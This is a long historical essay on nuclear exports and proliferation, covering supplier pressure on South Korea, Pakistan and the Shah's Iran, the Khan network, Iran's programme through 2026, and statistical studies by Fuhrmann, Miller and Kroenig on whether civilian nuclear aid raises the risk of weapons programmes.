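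People still disagree about whether Brazil had a nuclear weapons programme. Cirincione (2004), in *A Brief History of the Brazilian Nuclear Program*, argues that the military agreed only on acquiring the ability to make a bomb, and cared at least as much about submarines and national prestige. José Sarney, Brazil's president in the late 1980s, said in 2005 that the military had sought nuclear weapons to counter Argentina. Brazilians who spoke to the Carnegie Endowment (2014) described their country's interest in nuclear explosives as more ambiguous than South Africa's, because civilian leaders had blocked it.

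Civilians returned to power in 1985 and began inviting Argentine leaders to see the secret plants. On 17 September 1990 President Fernando Collor de Mello closed the Cachimbo site by throwing two shovels of lime into the shaft. A week later he told the United Nations that Brazil rejected all nuclear explosions, even peaceful ones. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency whose staff inspect both countries' plants alongside IAEA inspectors. Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998.

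Brazil never made a bomb and the inspected plants produced no bomb material, so Schmidt could have claimed that he was right. But the enrichment plant was harmless largely because it didn't work. The Americans had worried most that technology from inspected plants would leak into secret ones. In 1989, critics in West Germany argued that Brazil had misused German technology in the parallel programme, while defenders pointed out that the two programmes had separate institutions and budgets. The plant that came closest to making bomb material used centrifuges, which Bonn had refused to sell, and in the end Brazil's politicians stopped the military programme.

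### The South Korean contract

In 1975 a French company agreed to build a pilot reprocessing plant for South Korea. The country had just begun to acquire power reactors. Its president, Park Chung Hee, had doubted American protection since President Nixon withdrew a division of troops in 1971, and American officials suspected that he wanted plutonium for weapons.

Washington put most of its pressure on the buyer, South Korea. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memorandum by Lodal and Elliott of the National Security Council staff, described a plan to tell Seoul that the plant could endanger American nuclear help, above all a government loan for its second American reactor, Kori-2. When Seoul did not give in, State Department officials proposed a blunter message in Kissinger's name, saying that the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in Kori-2 credits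 if South Korea went ahead. The threat was credible because the responsible committees had already warned that they would probably not approve the money while the plant was planned.

The Koreans asked why Japan could have a reprocessing plant and they could not. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, replied that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified border with North Korea, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). In December 1975 Seoul asked for "concrete information" about the help it would get if it cancelled the plant. Canada was negotiating to sell South Korea a reactor but, after India's 1974 nuclear test, would not complete the sale unless Seoul promised never to build the reprocessing plant. South Korea gave up the plant in January 1976. Sneider was still reporting on his progress on 14 January, according to the Wilson Center Digital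 Archive's *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1976).

The pressure worked because South Korea depended heavily on the countries applying it. About 40,000 American soldiers defended it, and the United States supplied the credit for its reactors and the uranium that fuelled them. France did not fight for the contract, and the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*, which summarises declassified documents, lists French cooperation among the reasons for the success. Washington had no such hold over Brazil, which had no American garrison and had a seller willing to defy the United States.

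Park remained interested in nuclear weapons after giving up the plant. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, the United States threatened to break the alliance over the work that continued after 1975.

### France and Pakistan

Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had decided in 1972 to seek a bomb, after Pakistan lost a war with India. India's nuclear test in 1974 made the effort more urgent. The same French company agreed to build a large reprocessing plant at Chashma. France insisted on IAEA inspection, but the plant made little commercial sense because Pakistan had only one small power reactor, supplied by Canada, and so very little used fuel to recycle.

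Kissinger met Bhutto in August 1976 and offered him attack aircraft if he dropped the reprocessing plant. Bhutto refused. Carter then turned to the French, who proved easier to persuade. In December 1976 France announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, though it kept the Pakistani contract. Less than two months later it told the West Germans that it would give up that contract too if Carter could persuade Pakistan to agree. By late October 1977 it had decided to withdraw whether or not Pakistan agreed. It then proposed changing the plant so that it would not produce pure plutonium. Pakistan refused, which gave France a reason to withdraw in 1978.

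The French gave proliferation as their reason. Jean-Marie Soutou, a senior diplomat, told the West Germans that this was a military question in which commercial considerations "always have to take a backseat". President Giscard d'Estaing warned Schmidt that France did not want to become an accomplice to the Brazilian sale. They may have meant it, but Hilfrich shows that France also had less to lose by giving up such exports. It had its own large reprocessing industry, and treating foreign fuel in France was more profitable than building reprocessing plants abroad. KWU had nothing comparable to sell instead. France also already had the bomb, so giving up an export did not raise the question of equal status that troubled Bonn.

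American discretion probably helped. Dawn's *US lobbied to stop Pakistan nuclear drive* quotes a secret memorandum in which Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, advised a "low profile" on the French decision because appearing to give in to the United States would "severely embarrass" Giscard. Carter had not been as discreet with Schmidt the year before.

Some French involvement continued after the cancellation. In September 1978 American diplomats in Islamabad were tracking a sale of French trucks that had been part of the arrangement (*Pakistan Reprocessing vs. French Commercial Deals*, 1978, Wilson Center Digital Archive). That November French civil engineers were still at Chashma and kept Paris informed about the site. The company had handed over most of the plans before the cancellation, and Pakistan used what it had learned to build a smaller plant near Islamabad.

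### The theft from Urenco

By the time France withdrew, uranium enrichment offered Pakistan a more promising route to a bomb than the reprocessing plant. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco. The firm had him translate secret documents about centrifuges, and he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo without the required clearance. In 1974 he wrote to Bhutto offering to help. A colleague, Frits Veerman, reported him, and his employers moved him to less sensitive work. Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975, taking copies of designs and a list of Urenco's suppliers.

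Ruud Lubbers said in 2005 that when he was Dutch economics minister, the CIA asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to watch him. If Lubbers remembered correctly, American officials knew about the leak years before they understood how serious it was. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly served with the summons.

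The Dutch government had meanwhile taken the hardest line in Europe against the Brazilian deal. From December 1976 it held up Urenco's fuel deliveries to Brazil until it had stricter terms for storing plutonium. Schmidt complained that he would not let the Dutch parliament reduce West Germany to "a third-rate country". The Netherlands was very careful about this sale, which it could control, but a year earlier it had lost centrifuge designs, which were more dangerous, through a subcontractor's office.

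Khan's list of suppliers was almost as useful as the designs. Pakistan's agents could buy metal, pumps and electrical equipment from ordinary companies in Europe and North America, so Pakistan did not need to buy an enrichment plant, which any government would have noticed. Many of these goods also had civilian industrial uses, and export controls did not cover them. American officials called this the "gray area". The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*, a collection of declassified documents, shows that the CIA and the State Department did not realise until 1978 that Pakistan was moving quickly to build a centrifuge plant.

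In one case, Pakistani agents used an intermediary to order inverters, which control electric current, from a British manufacturer. The British government decided to block the order but worried about its relations with Pakistan, which was already angry over the French withdrawal. A Foreign Office paper, *Page 121 from FCO 372113* (2023), suggested making the decision easier to accept by telling Pakistan that Britain was introducing general controls on such equipment, and that these happened to cover this order.

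Britain and the United States then ran a secret campaign to persuade other governments to block similar orders, according to the National Security Archive (2011). The campaign had little chance of success, because Pakistan could look for another company whenever one refused. The Indian newspaper DNA reported from the declassified files that senior American officials rated the prospects of stopping the programme as "poor". The exporters' governments had not decided to sell anything dangerous, and most did not know what the companies were shipping, so these cases are weak evidence of how governments judged the risks. They do show that a buyer with the knowledge and a list of suppliers can get a lot without a government's consent.

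### The American certificates

American policy towards Pakistan after 1979 is much better evidence of what a government believed. The United States was supplying Pakistan with weapons and money, through both sales and aid, rather than selling it nuclear technology. The laws governing that support were meant to stop it if Pakistan pursued a bomb, and officials privately recorded what they knew.

In April 1979 Carter cut off most aid to Pakistan under a 1976 law sponsored by Senator Stuart Symington, which barred aid to countries that imported enrichment technology without full inspection. In December the Soviet army invaded neighbouring Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as the route for arming the Afghan resistance. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, wrote to Carter on 26 December that "our security policy toward Pakistan cannot be dictated by our nonproliferation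 policy". General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977, dismissed Carter's offer of $400 million as "peanuts". In 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration offered $3.2 billion over six years and agreed to sell 40 F-16 fighters, and Congress waived the Symington law for that period.

Reagan's officials argued that a better-armed Pakistan would feel less need for a bomb. In terms of the inequality, they claimed that the aid made *d* negative. If they had believed this firmly, evidence that Pakistan was still pursuing a bomb should have changed the policy. They had such evidence by July 1982, when Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia with it. Zia denied everything, and Walters reported that Zia either did not know or was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met". That November George Shultz, the secretary of state, told Reagan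 of overwhelming evidence that Zia was breaking his promises, but warned against a rupture. The aid continued even after a State Department paper of June 1983 cited "unambiguous evidence" that Pakistan was working on a nuclear weapon.

In 1985 Congress passed an amendment, named after Senator Larry Pressler, that made American aid to Pakistan conditional on a yearly certification. The president had to certify that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. The administration accepted this wording because it was less strict than a rival proposal that would probably have ended the aid. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush signed the certification every year from 1985 to 1989.

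The first half of the certificate was defensible on a literal reading, since a country that had bomb material and components but had not assembled them did not possess a device. The second half was much harder to reconcile with the intelligence, because Pakistan's programme had advanced every year while it received the aid. In 1984 Reagan had asked Zia not to enrich uranium above 5 percent, and Pakistan went far beyond that. In July 1987 American customs agents arrested a Pakistani-born Canadian who was trying to buy special steel for the enrichment plant. Kenneth Adelman, who then ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote to the White House that Zia had lied again. Another law required Reagan to cut off aid over such smuggling, but he waived it in January 1988. That November he told Congress that it might soon become difficult or impossible to judge whether Pakistan had a weapon.

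Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush did not sign the certificate, and most American aid stopped, along with the delivery of F-16s that Pakistan had already paid for. Many Pakistanis concluded that this happened because Washington no longer needed them. The change may not have been purely cynical, since American analysts now believed that Pakistan had shaped uranium into parts for bombs. But American leaders had long been convinced that Pakistan was seeking a bomb, and they had cared more about the war in Afghanistan. Brzezinski described that order of priorities in 1979, before Pakistan had enriched enough uranium for a single weapon, and Reagan's administration kept to it for eight years.

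They probably underestimated the harm. From the late 1980s Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through the network of agents and suppliers that had served Pakistan. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian officials diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts, and Libya soon handed over its equipment and drawings for a bomb. Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, saying he had acted without his government's approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. The United States, which by then needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda, accepted the pardon, and Pakistan never let American investigators question him.

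## Reactors for the Shah's Iran

Pakistan was an American ally that was secretly working on a bomb. In Iran, American officials also worried that a friendly ruler might fall and an enemy might inherit his reactors. They wrote this down in 1974, while preparing to sell eight power reactors to the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi. A revolution drove him out less than five years later.

### The Tehran reactor and the Shah's plan

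The United States and Iran signed an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation in March 1957. In 1967 the United States supplied a research reactor for Tehran that produced 5 megawatts of heat, an eighth as much as India's CIRUS. It also sent hot cells and about 5.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent, which was bomb-grade but only about a fifth of the amount the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Iran signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the day it opened for signature in 1968 and accepted inspections.

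The rise in oil prices in 1973 made the Shah much richer and more ambitious. In 1974 he announced that Iran would build about 23,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity within roughly twenty years. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor makes 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, the finished programme would have made 4,600 kilograms a year, enough for more than 500 bombs.

The Shah said that Iran needed other sources of energy because its oil would eventually run out. American officials doubted that the Iranian economy could use so much nuclear electricity so soon. They also noticed that the energy ministry, which would presumably have used the power, had little part in the decisions. Those were made by the new Atomic Energy Organization of Iran and its head, Akbar Etemad, a physicist trained in Switzerland.

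European companies won the first orders. The German builder KWU, which was also selling reactors to Brazil, started work in 1975 on two reactors of about 1,200 megawatts each at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast. A French company agreed to build two more. Iran also lent France $1 billion towards an enrichment plant there, run by the company Eurodif, in return for a share of the uranium.

Iran had few people who could run all this, so Etemad sent students to the West to learn to operate reactors and staff laboratories. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed in 1975 to train a group of them. Wesolowsky (2015) credits American training with giving Iran its first professional nuclear engineers.

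### What American officials feared

India's nuclear test in May 1974 made American officials pay closer attention to Iran. In June a journalist asked the Shah whether Iran would have nuclear weapons, and reports quoted him as answering "without any doubt, and sooner than one would think". His officials denied the quote, saying he had told the journalist that Iran was not thinking of building weapons but might reconsider if other countries did.

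The National Security Archive has published the memoranda that American officials wrote that summer. Defence Department staff noted that the planned power stations would give Iran the means to make hundreds of nuclear weapons. State Department officials worried that if the Shah's dictatorship collapsed, dissidents or terrorists might seize nuclear material. They added that "an aggressive successor to the Shah" might want nuclear weapons to complete Iran's military dominance of the region. If the Shah was still alive in the 1980s, had the necessary plants and saw other countries building bombs, CIA analysts wrote in August, "we have no doubt that Iran will follow suit".

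They had strong reasons to sell anyway. The United States was heading into a recession, and American companies hoped to earn about $6.4 billion from the reactors. Washington also relied on the Shah to protect its interests in the Gulf. Fuhrmann argues in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that Washington meant its nuclear help to strengthen the alliance and influence Iran's policy on oil prices.

Kissinger told The Washington Post in 2005 that he did not think proliferation had come up in the talks, because Iran was an ally and the deal was commercial. That account conflicts with his own papers, which show that in January 1977 he told a government advisory committee that "we should move heaven and earth" to curb proliferation, even if that gained only a decade.

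### The argument over reprocessing

The main dispute was over who would control the plutonium in used American fuel. The Shah claimed the right to reprocess the fuel in Iran, and American officials wanted a veto. In December 1974 the State Department looked for terms strict enough to keep Congress from rejecting the agreement but not so strict that the Shah would buy elsewhere.

President Ford's staff gave him five options the following spring. At one end, the United States would insist on deciding where anyone reprocessed or stored the plutonium. At the other, Iran would get the same right to reprocess as every other country except Israel and Egypt. Ford chose a middle course, which Kissinger set out in *National Security Decision Memorandum 292* on 22 April 1975. The United States would keep its veto, but would tell Iran that it was more likely to approve reprocessing in a plant shared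 by several countries. If Iran refused, the negotiators could approve a shared plant in Iran, as long as the country supplying the technology helped to run it.

Ford also tied the amount of fuel to sales. Iran could have enough American fuel for the reactors it bought from American companies, or for all its reactors if it invested in a private enrichment plant in the United States.

The Shah complained that the Americans wanted things "that the French or Germans would never dream of doing". In February 1976 Ford sent Robert Seamans, who ran the government's energy research agency, to talk to him. Seamans reported to Ford in *Memorandum From the Administrator of the Energy Research and Development Administration* that the Shah said Iran had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would keep its word. The Shah also said Iran could never build enough weapons to deter the Soviet Union, so it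 had no reason to want any. Seamans concluded that the Shah would not accept a permanent American veto.

Brent Scowcroft, who had succeeded Kissinger as national security adviser, wanted to compromise. He wrote in *Memorandum from the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the lack of an agreement was "a serious irritant" in relations with the country and was holding up Iran's investment in the American enrichment plant. The Defense Department disliked his proposal because of its effect on proliferation.

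Ford approved the compromise on 20 April 1976, in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 324* (1976). His negotiators were to seek a firm commitment to a shared plant and suggest that Pakistan might join it instead of building its own. If Iran tried and failed to find partners, the United States could buy back the used fuel or exchange it for fresh fuel. If it did neither, Iran could reprocess in its own plant, under IAEA safeguards and, if necessary, with American staff present. Ford was agreeing to tolerate an Iranian plant as a last resort, though people have sometimes described this as an offer to sell Iran one.

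Iran still refused an American veto. That July West Germany signed a nuclear agreement with Iran, and the West German ambassador, von Staden, conceded that the agreement would not prevent reprocessing there. Kissinger replied that the United States did not approve. In August he told the Shah that a purely Iranian reprocessing plant was unacceptable, and he planned to buy back the fuel every time so that Iran would never have any to reprocess. A Pentagon official thought the terms too generous and drew a cartoon of Uncle Sam inviting the Shah to walk all over him.

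Carter was stricter. In 1977 his State Department put on hold an Iranian request for 20.2 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for the Tehran reactor, which, together with the fuel supplied earlier, would have been almost enough for one bomb. The following year his negotiators secured a draft agreement that barred Iran from reprocessing American fuel on its own soil. Officials of both countries initialled it in the summer of 1978, but the Shah's government was collapsing and neither side signed.

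The two administrations held up a sale worth billions of dollars for four years over these terms, so they probably took the danger seriously. But some of their firmness came from Congress, which would have blocked a weaker agreement whatever officials privately thought. Ford's retreat on reprocessing also shows his government was willing to accept some extra risk to please the Shah.

### Which conditions would have survived a revolution

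American officials had warned about a hostile successor to the Shah, but most of the terms they negotiated depended on the cooperation of whoever governed Iran. A new government could ignore the American veto and expel American staff, and inspectors could only report violations.

Buying back the used fuel would have offered better protection, because a new government could not seize plutonium that had already left the country. Ford allowed his negotiators to give up this condition if they had to. Carter's draft dropped it and allowed Iran to store used fuel at home. But Carter's ban on reprocessing in Iran would have left a new government without an American-approved plant for extracting the plutonium.

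It is easy to underestimate this danger when the present ruler is a friend. Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile government has a 2 percent chance of taking power in any given year. A reactor may run for forty years, and the chance of at least one such takeover in that time is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

or about 55 percent. The seller could trust the present ruler completely and still face a considerable *d*. It also receives most of its money, and much of the goodwill, early in that period. The Americans may have had all this in mind when they wrote about the Shah's successor, but in Iran the change came before they had delivered a single power reactor.

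### What outlived 1979

The revolutionary government cancelled most of the Shah's programme. KWU stopped work at Bushehr with the first reactor about 80 percent complete, and Iraq bombed the site repeatedly during its war with Iran. Many Iranian nuclear specialists left the country. The government began to revive the programme in the mid-1980s, during the war.

The Islamic Republic inherited the Atomic Energy Organization, which still runs Iran's civilian programme, and plans for a nuclear centre at Isfahan. In 1977 scientists from Oak Ridge, an American nuclear laboratory, had heard a briefing on these plans. They thought the centre unusually large, noted that it would have a big hot laboratory, and concluded that the centre "bears watching".

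Some of the people stayed or came back. Ali Akbar Salehi, who finished a doctorate in nuclear engineering at MIT in 1977, later ran the Atomic Energy Organization. In 2015 he negotiated the technical limits on Iran's programme with Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary, who had taught at MIT.

From 1988 to 1992 Iranian scientists irradiated uranium in the Tehran reactor and secretly separated plutonium from it, though they obtained well under a gram. The United States had stopped supplying fuel after the revolution, so Iran paid Argentina to convert the reactor to uranium enriched to just under 20 percent. By 2010 that fuel was running out and talks on a replacement had failed. Iran began enriching its own uranium to 20 percent, saying the reactor needed it to make medical isotopes.

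Enriching uranium to 20 percent was a big step towards a bomb. In the earlier example of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, enriching to 20 percent uranium-235 leaves 35 atoms, and enriching to 90 percent leaves 8. The Tehran reactor contributed little material to a bomb programme, but it gave Iran a civilian reason to do most of the work of making bomb-grade uranium.

Suppliers had good reasons to withhold nuclear material from a hostile government, but doing so had also strengthened Iran's argument for making its own. After the revolution, France refused to deliver Iran's share of the Eurodif uranium, and the two governments argued about the money until 1991. Iranian officials could then say that foreign suppliers would abandon them whenever politics changed.

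### How much Western aid mattered

Most of what Iran needed for enrichment came from elsewhere, and after 1979.

| Supplier | What Iran received | What Iran did with it |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1957–79 | Tehran reactor, 93 percent enriched fuel, hot cells, training | Small plutonium experiments; a reason to enrich to 20 percent; some of its later staff |
| West Germany, 1975–79 | Two unfinished reactors at Bushehr | Russia completed one as a power station |
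| Khan network, from 1987 | Centrifuge designs and parts | Built its enrichment plants |
| China, 1985–97 | Small research reactors, about 1.8 tons of natural uranium, plans for a plant to turn uranium into gas | Tested enrichment and reprocessing methods; built the gas plant at Isfahan |
| Russia, from 1995 | The completed Bushehr reactor, its fuel and training | Makes electricity and sends the used fuel back |

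Fuhrmann argues that the American aid, though given for civilian purposes, still indirectly helped a weapons programme, and he cites the plutonium experiments as evidence. He is among the experts who want buyers to give up enrichment and reprocessing.

One objection is that the Iranian programme that has frightened other governments runs on uranium, while the American reactor, the hot cells and the German power station all offered a plutonium route to a bomb. Iran got little from that route. Its centrifuges came from the Khan network, and the plant that feeds them was a Chinese design. Western governments had tried to prevent this kind of help. On this view, a government that wanted a bomb could have bought the same things without having had an American reactor, as long as it could find people to use them.

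Finding those people is difficult, and on this point Fuhrmann's case is stronger than the plutonium experiments suggest. Libya, like Iran, bought centrifuges from the Khan network, but it never enriched any uranium. Iran did, although it took almost twenty years. Iran had more engineers and an established nuclear agency, and it owed both partly to the Shah's programme. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that programme, because Libya had a Soviet research reactor and had sent students abroad too. Iran was also a larger country with better universities, and some of its students would have learned nuclear engineering without a government programme.

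Western aid probably made Iran's later progress easier but was not essential to it. Training seems to have helped Iran the most, though it worried American officials in the 1970s much less than plutonium did.

It is also hard to say whether the revolution made an Iranian bomb more likely, since the Shah might have built one himself. Fitzpatrick, an expert whom Wesolowsky interviewed, says that the Shah clearly had a weapons programme in mind but did not get far, partly because Washington changed its policy on sensitive technology. If so, the Americans were right to ask for limits while the Shah was still in power.

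### Iran's programme since 2015

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. After years of sanctions and negotiation, Iran reached an agreement in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and not reprocess fuel. It also accepted more intrusive inspections and shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. In return, the other governments lifted many sanctions.

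Byrne and Burr (2015) write in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that the disputes of the 1970s "uncannily prefigured" these talks. In both periods Iran claimed a right to the whole fuel cycle under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States tried to limit how Iran used that right. This time the American terms included removing nuclear material from Iran.

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, returned to 20 percent enrichment in January 2021, and reached 60 percent that April. In the example of 1,000 atoms, enriching to 60 percent leaves about 12 atoms, and reaching 90 percent requires removing only about 4 more.

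Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if it enriched the material further. Israel and the United States argued that Iran was too close to a weapon, but the agency said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

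The IAEA had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites until the bombing, and Iran has not let it back into the bombed ones since. The bombing reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but it also ended the inspections from which other governments had learned how much enriched uranium Iran had. By June 2026 the agency had no information about the stockpile, and its inspectors were "unable to discharge" their responsibilities, according to AP's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). The attack on Osirak in 1981 had raised a similar problem.

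By then there had been a second war, which began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump gave preventing an Iranian bomb as a main reason. In June the United States and Iran reached an interim deal, under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026)). The deal gave them two months to settle the future of the nuclear programme (Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026)). In October Vice President JD Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity as a condition for ending the war.

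In November Trump suggested that talks might avert another major round of fighting (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). The IAEA was meanwhile growing more concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began, and they still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

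The fate of Iran's enriched uranium is still a central dispute, as the fate of the Shah's used fuel was in 1976. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has repeated that Iran will not send the uranium abroad under any deal with the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

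## Did civilian aid spread the bomb? The statistical evidence

India, Israel, Iraq, Pakistan and Iran are famous nuclear customers because a sale to them went wrong, or nearly did. Most customers never tried to build a bomb, and any estimate of how much civilian aid raises the risk has to include them too. Since 2009 several political scientists have tried to make such estimates with data on most of the world's countries. They disagree, largely because they count different things as aid.

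### Kennedy's fear

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said that an American president in the 1970s might have to face 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Only six more countries have built a nuclear explosive since then: China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa dismantled its bombs around 1990, so nine countries have them now.

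The civilian industry spread much further. The United States alone had nuclear agreements with 39 countries by 1960. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) lists 28 countries that had built, begun or inherited a power reactor by 2009 and had never pursued nuclear weapons, among them Japan, Finland, Mexico and Ukraine. Miller counts a country as having pursued the bomb if its government took a serious step, such as a cabinet decision to build one or work on equipment that has no other use. By that definition, 17 countries have pursued the bomb since 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid. Seven of them got it, the six above and France.

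These totals are much better than Kennedy feared, but they don't show that civilian aid was harmless. A country that never wanted a bomb could receive any amount of help without building one, and the United States worked hard to stop some that did. To measure the effect of aid, researchers have to compare countries that received it with similar countries that did not.

### Fuhrmann on ordinary aid

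Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of governments signed between 1950 and 2000 to share nuclear technology, materials or knowledge for peaceful purposes. He found that countries receiving this aid were more likely both to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they faced a security threat.

The argument is that civilian aid leaves a country with nuclear engineers and a reactor, so it needs less time and money to build a bomb. Its leaders may then decide to build one when they fear a neighbour. India and Pakistan are Fuhrmann's two case studies. India already had a Canadian reactor and Canadian-trained staff when China tested its first bomb in 1964.

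Fuhrmann also found that a surprisingly wide range of aid raised the risk, from training scientists to supplying research or power reactors. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" aid does not exist, and that the main suppliers should reconsider their willingness to help. If he is right, *d* in the earlier inequality was above zero even for sales that most officials thought innocent. Its value also depended partly on how the buyer's neighbours would behave years later, which no seller could control.

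According to Miller's summary, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's 2014 article *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* found that countries that received the IAEA's technical help with the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire a bomb.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal a year later, and Fuhrmann joined the exchange. Any study of this kind is difficult because a government that secretly wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian aid.

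### An invented example

Suppose that, of 100 countries, 40 received civilian aid and nine began a weapons programme. A researcher could sort these countries in three ways.

| Group of countries | Number | Began a weapons programme | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received aid | 40 | 6 | 15 |
| Received no aid | 60 | 3 | 5 |
| Already wanted a bomb, received aid | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Already wanted a bomb, received no aid | 5 | 3 | 60 |
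| Did not want a bomb, received aid | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Did not want a bomb, received no aid | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Received aid, without two countries that signed but got nothing | 38 | 4 | 11 |
| Received no aid, with those two countries | 62 | 5 | 8 |

Going by the top two rows, aid tripled the risk, but that estimate rests on only nine programmes. If aid made no difference, six or more of them would still fall among the 40 aided countries about 9 percent of the time.

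In the next four rows, 15 countries wanted a bomb before anyone offered them aid. They got aid more often than the other countries did, and three in five of them began a programme with or without it. Aid had no effect in this invented example, but a researcher who did not know which governments secretly wanted a bomb would wrongly conclude that it had tripled the risk.

The last two rows depend on what counts as aid. Two of the six aided countries that began a programme had signed an agreement but never received anything from the seller. If those two are counted as unaided, aided countries are about 1.3 times as likely as unaided ones to start a programme, instead of three times.

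Adjusting for too much can also hide a real effect. Civilian aid may lead to a bomb by giving a country more nuclear engineers. Comparing only countries with equal numbers of engineers would miss that part of the effect. For this reason, Miller left several such factors out of his main calculations.

The small number of real cases is a problem throughout this field. Miller notes that statistical studies have found more than thirty factors that seem to predict the spread of nuclear weapons. That is nearly twice the number of countries that have pursued a bomb since 1954, so some of those factors are probably flukes.

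### Kroenig on sensitive aid

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a much narrower kind of help. He counted help designing or building a bomb, transfers of significant amounts of bomb-grade material, and help building fuel-cycle plants that could make such material. He left out reactors, training and uranium mining. By 2000 twelve countries had received this sensitive aid: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea. France was a supplier to five of them.

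Kroenig argues that sensitive aid lets a buyer skip the hardest stages of building a bomb. The supplier provides a working design and often sends people who know how to use it. That help matters with centrifuges, which spin at about the speed of sound and often crash when inexperienced engineers run them. In the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was fully working, and China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium and a bomb design. Iraq, which had received little sensitive aid, tried several ways of enriching uranium between 1981 and 1991 and failed with most of them. Aid can also save a buyer money and bring it close to a bomb before other governments have time to react.

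Other researchers doubt that equipment and designs are enough to build a bomb. Kroenig cites Alexander Montgomery, who argued in 2005 that buyers without long experience of weapons work would still struggle. Libya, which bought centrifuges but never enriched any uranium, fits that view, while Pakistan fits Kroenig's because the Chinese technicians brought the experience with them.

Kroenig's statistical test covered 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He used a Cox proportional-hazards model, which medical researchers use to study survival. It compares, year by year, the countries that still lack a bomb, and estimates how much each factor multiplies their chance of getting one. Kroenig adjusted for income, industry, long-running rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, type of government and foreign trade.

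The estimate for sensitive aid was 2.093 on a logarithmic scale, so the aid multiplies the chance by

*e*^2.093 ≈ 8.1

which is an increase of 711 percent. The margin of error is wide. Kroenig's standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 2.3 times to about 28 times. The starting chance is also very small, since nine countries got the bomb in 5,901 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about one in every 650. Industry had a larger effect than aid. Countries that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity were about 30 times as likely to get the bomb as similar countries below that level.

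Because suppliers do not choose their customers at random, Kroenig also compared recipients with the most similar countries that had received nothing. The estimated increase then rose to more than 1,200 percent. He could match countries on income or rivalry, but not on how badly their governments wanted a bomb. He dealt with that problem better by looking only at 18 countries that had weapons programmes. Among them, sensitive aid raised the chance of success by 338 percent, less than half the original figure. Some of the original effect therefore probably came from suppliers helping countries that were already trying to build a bomb.

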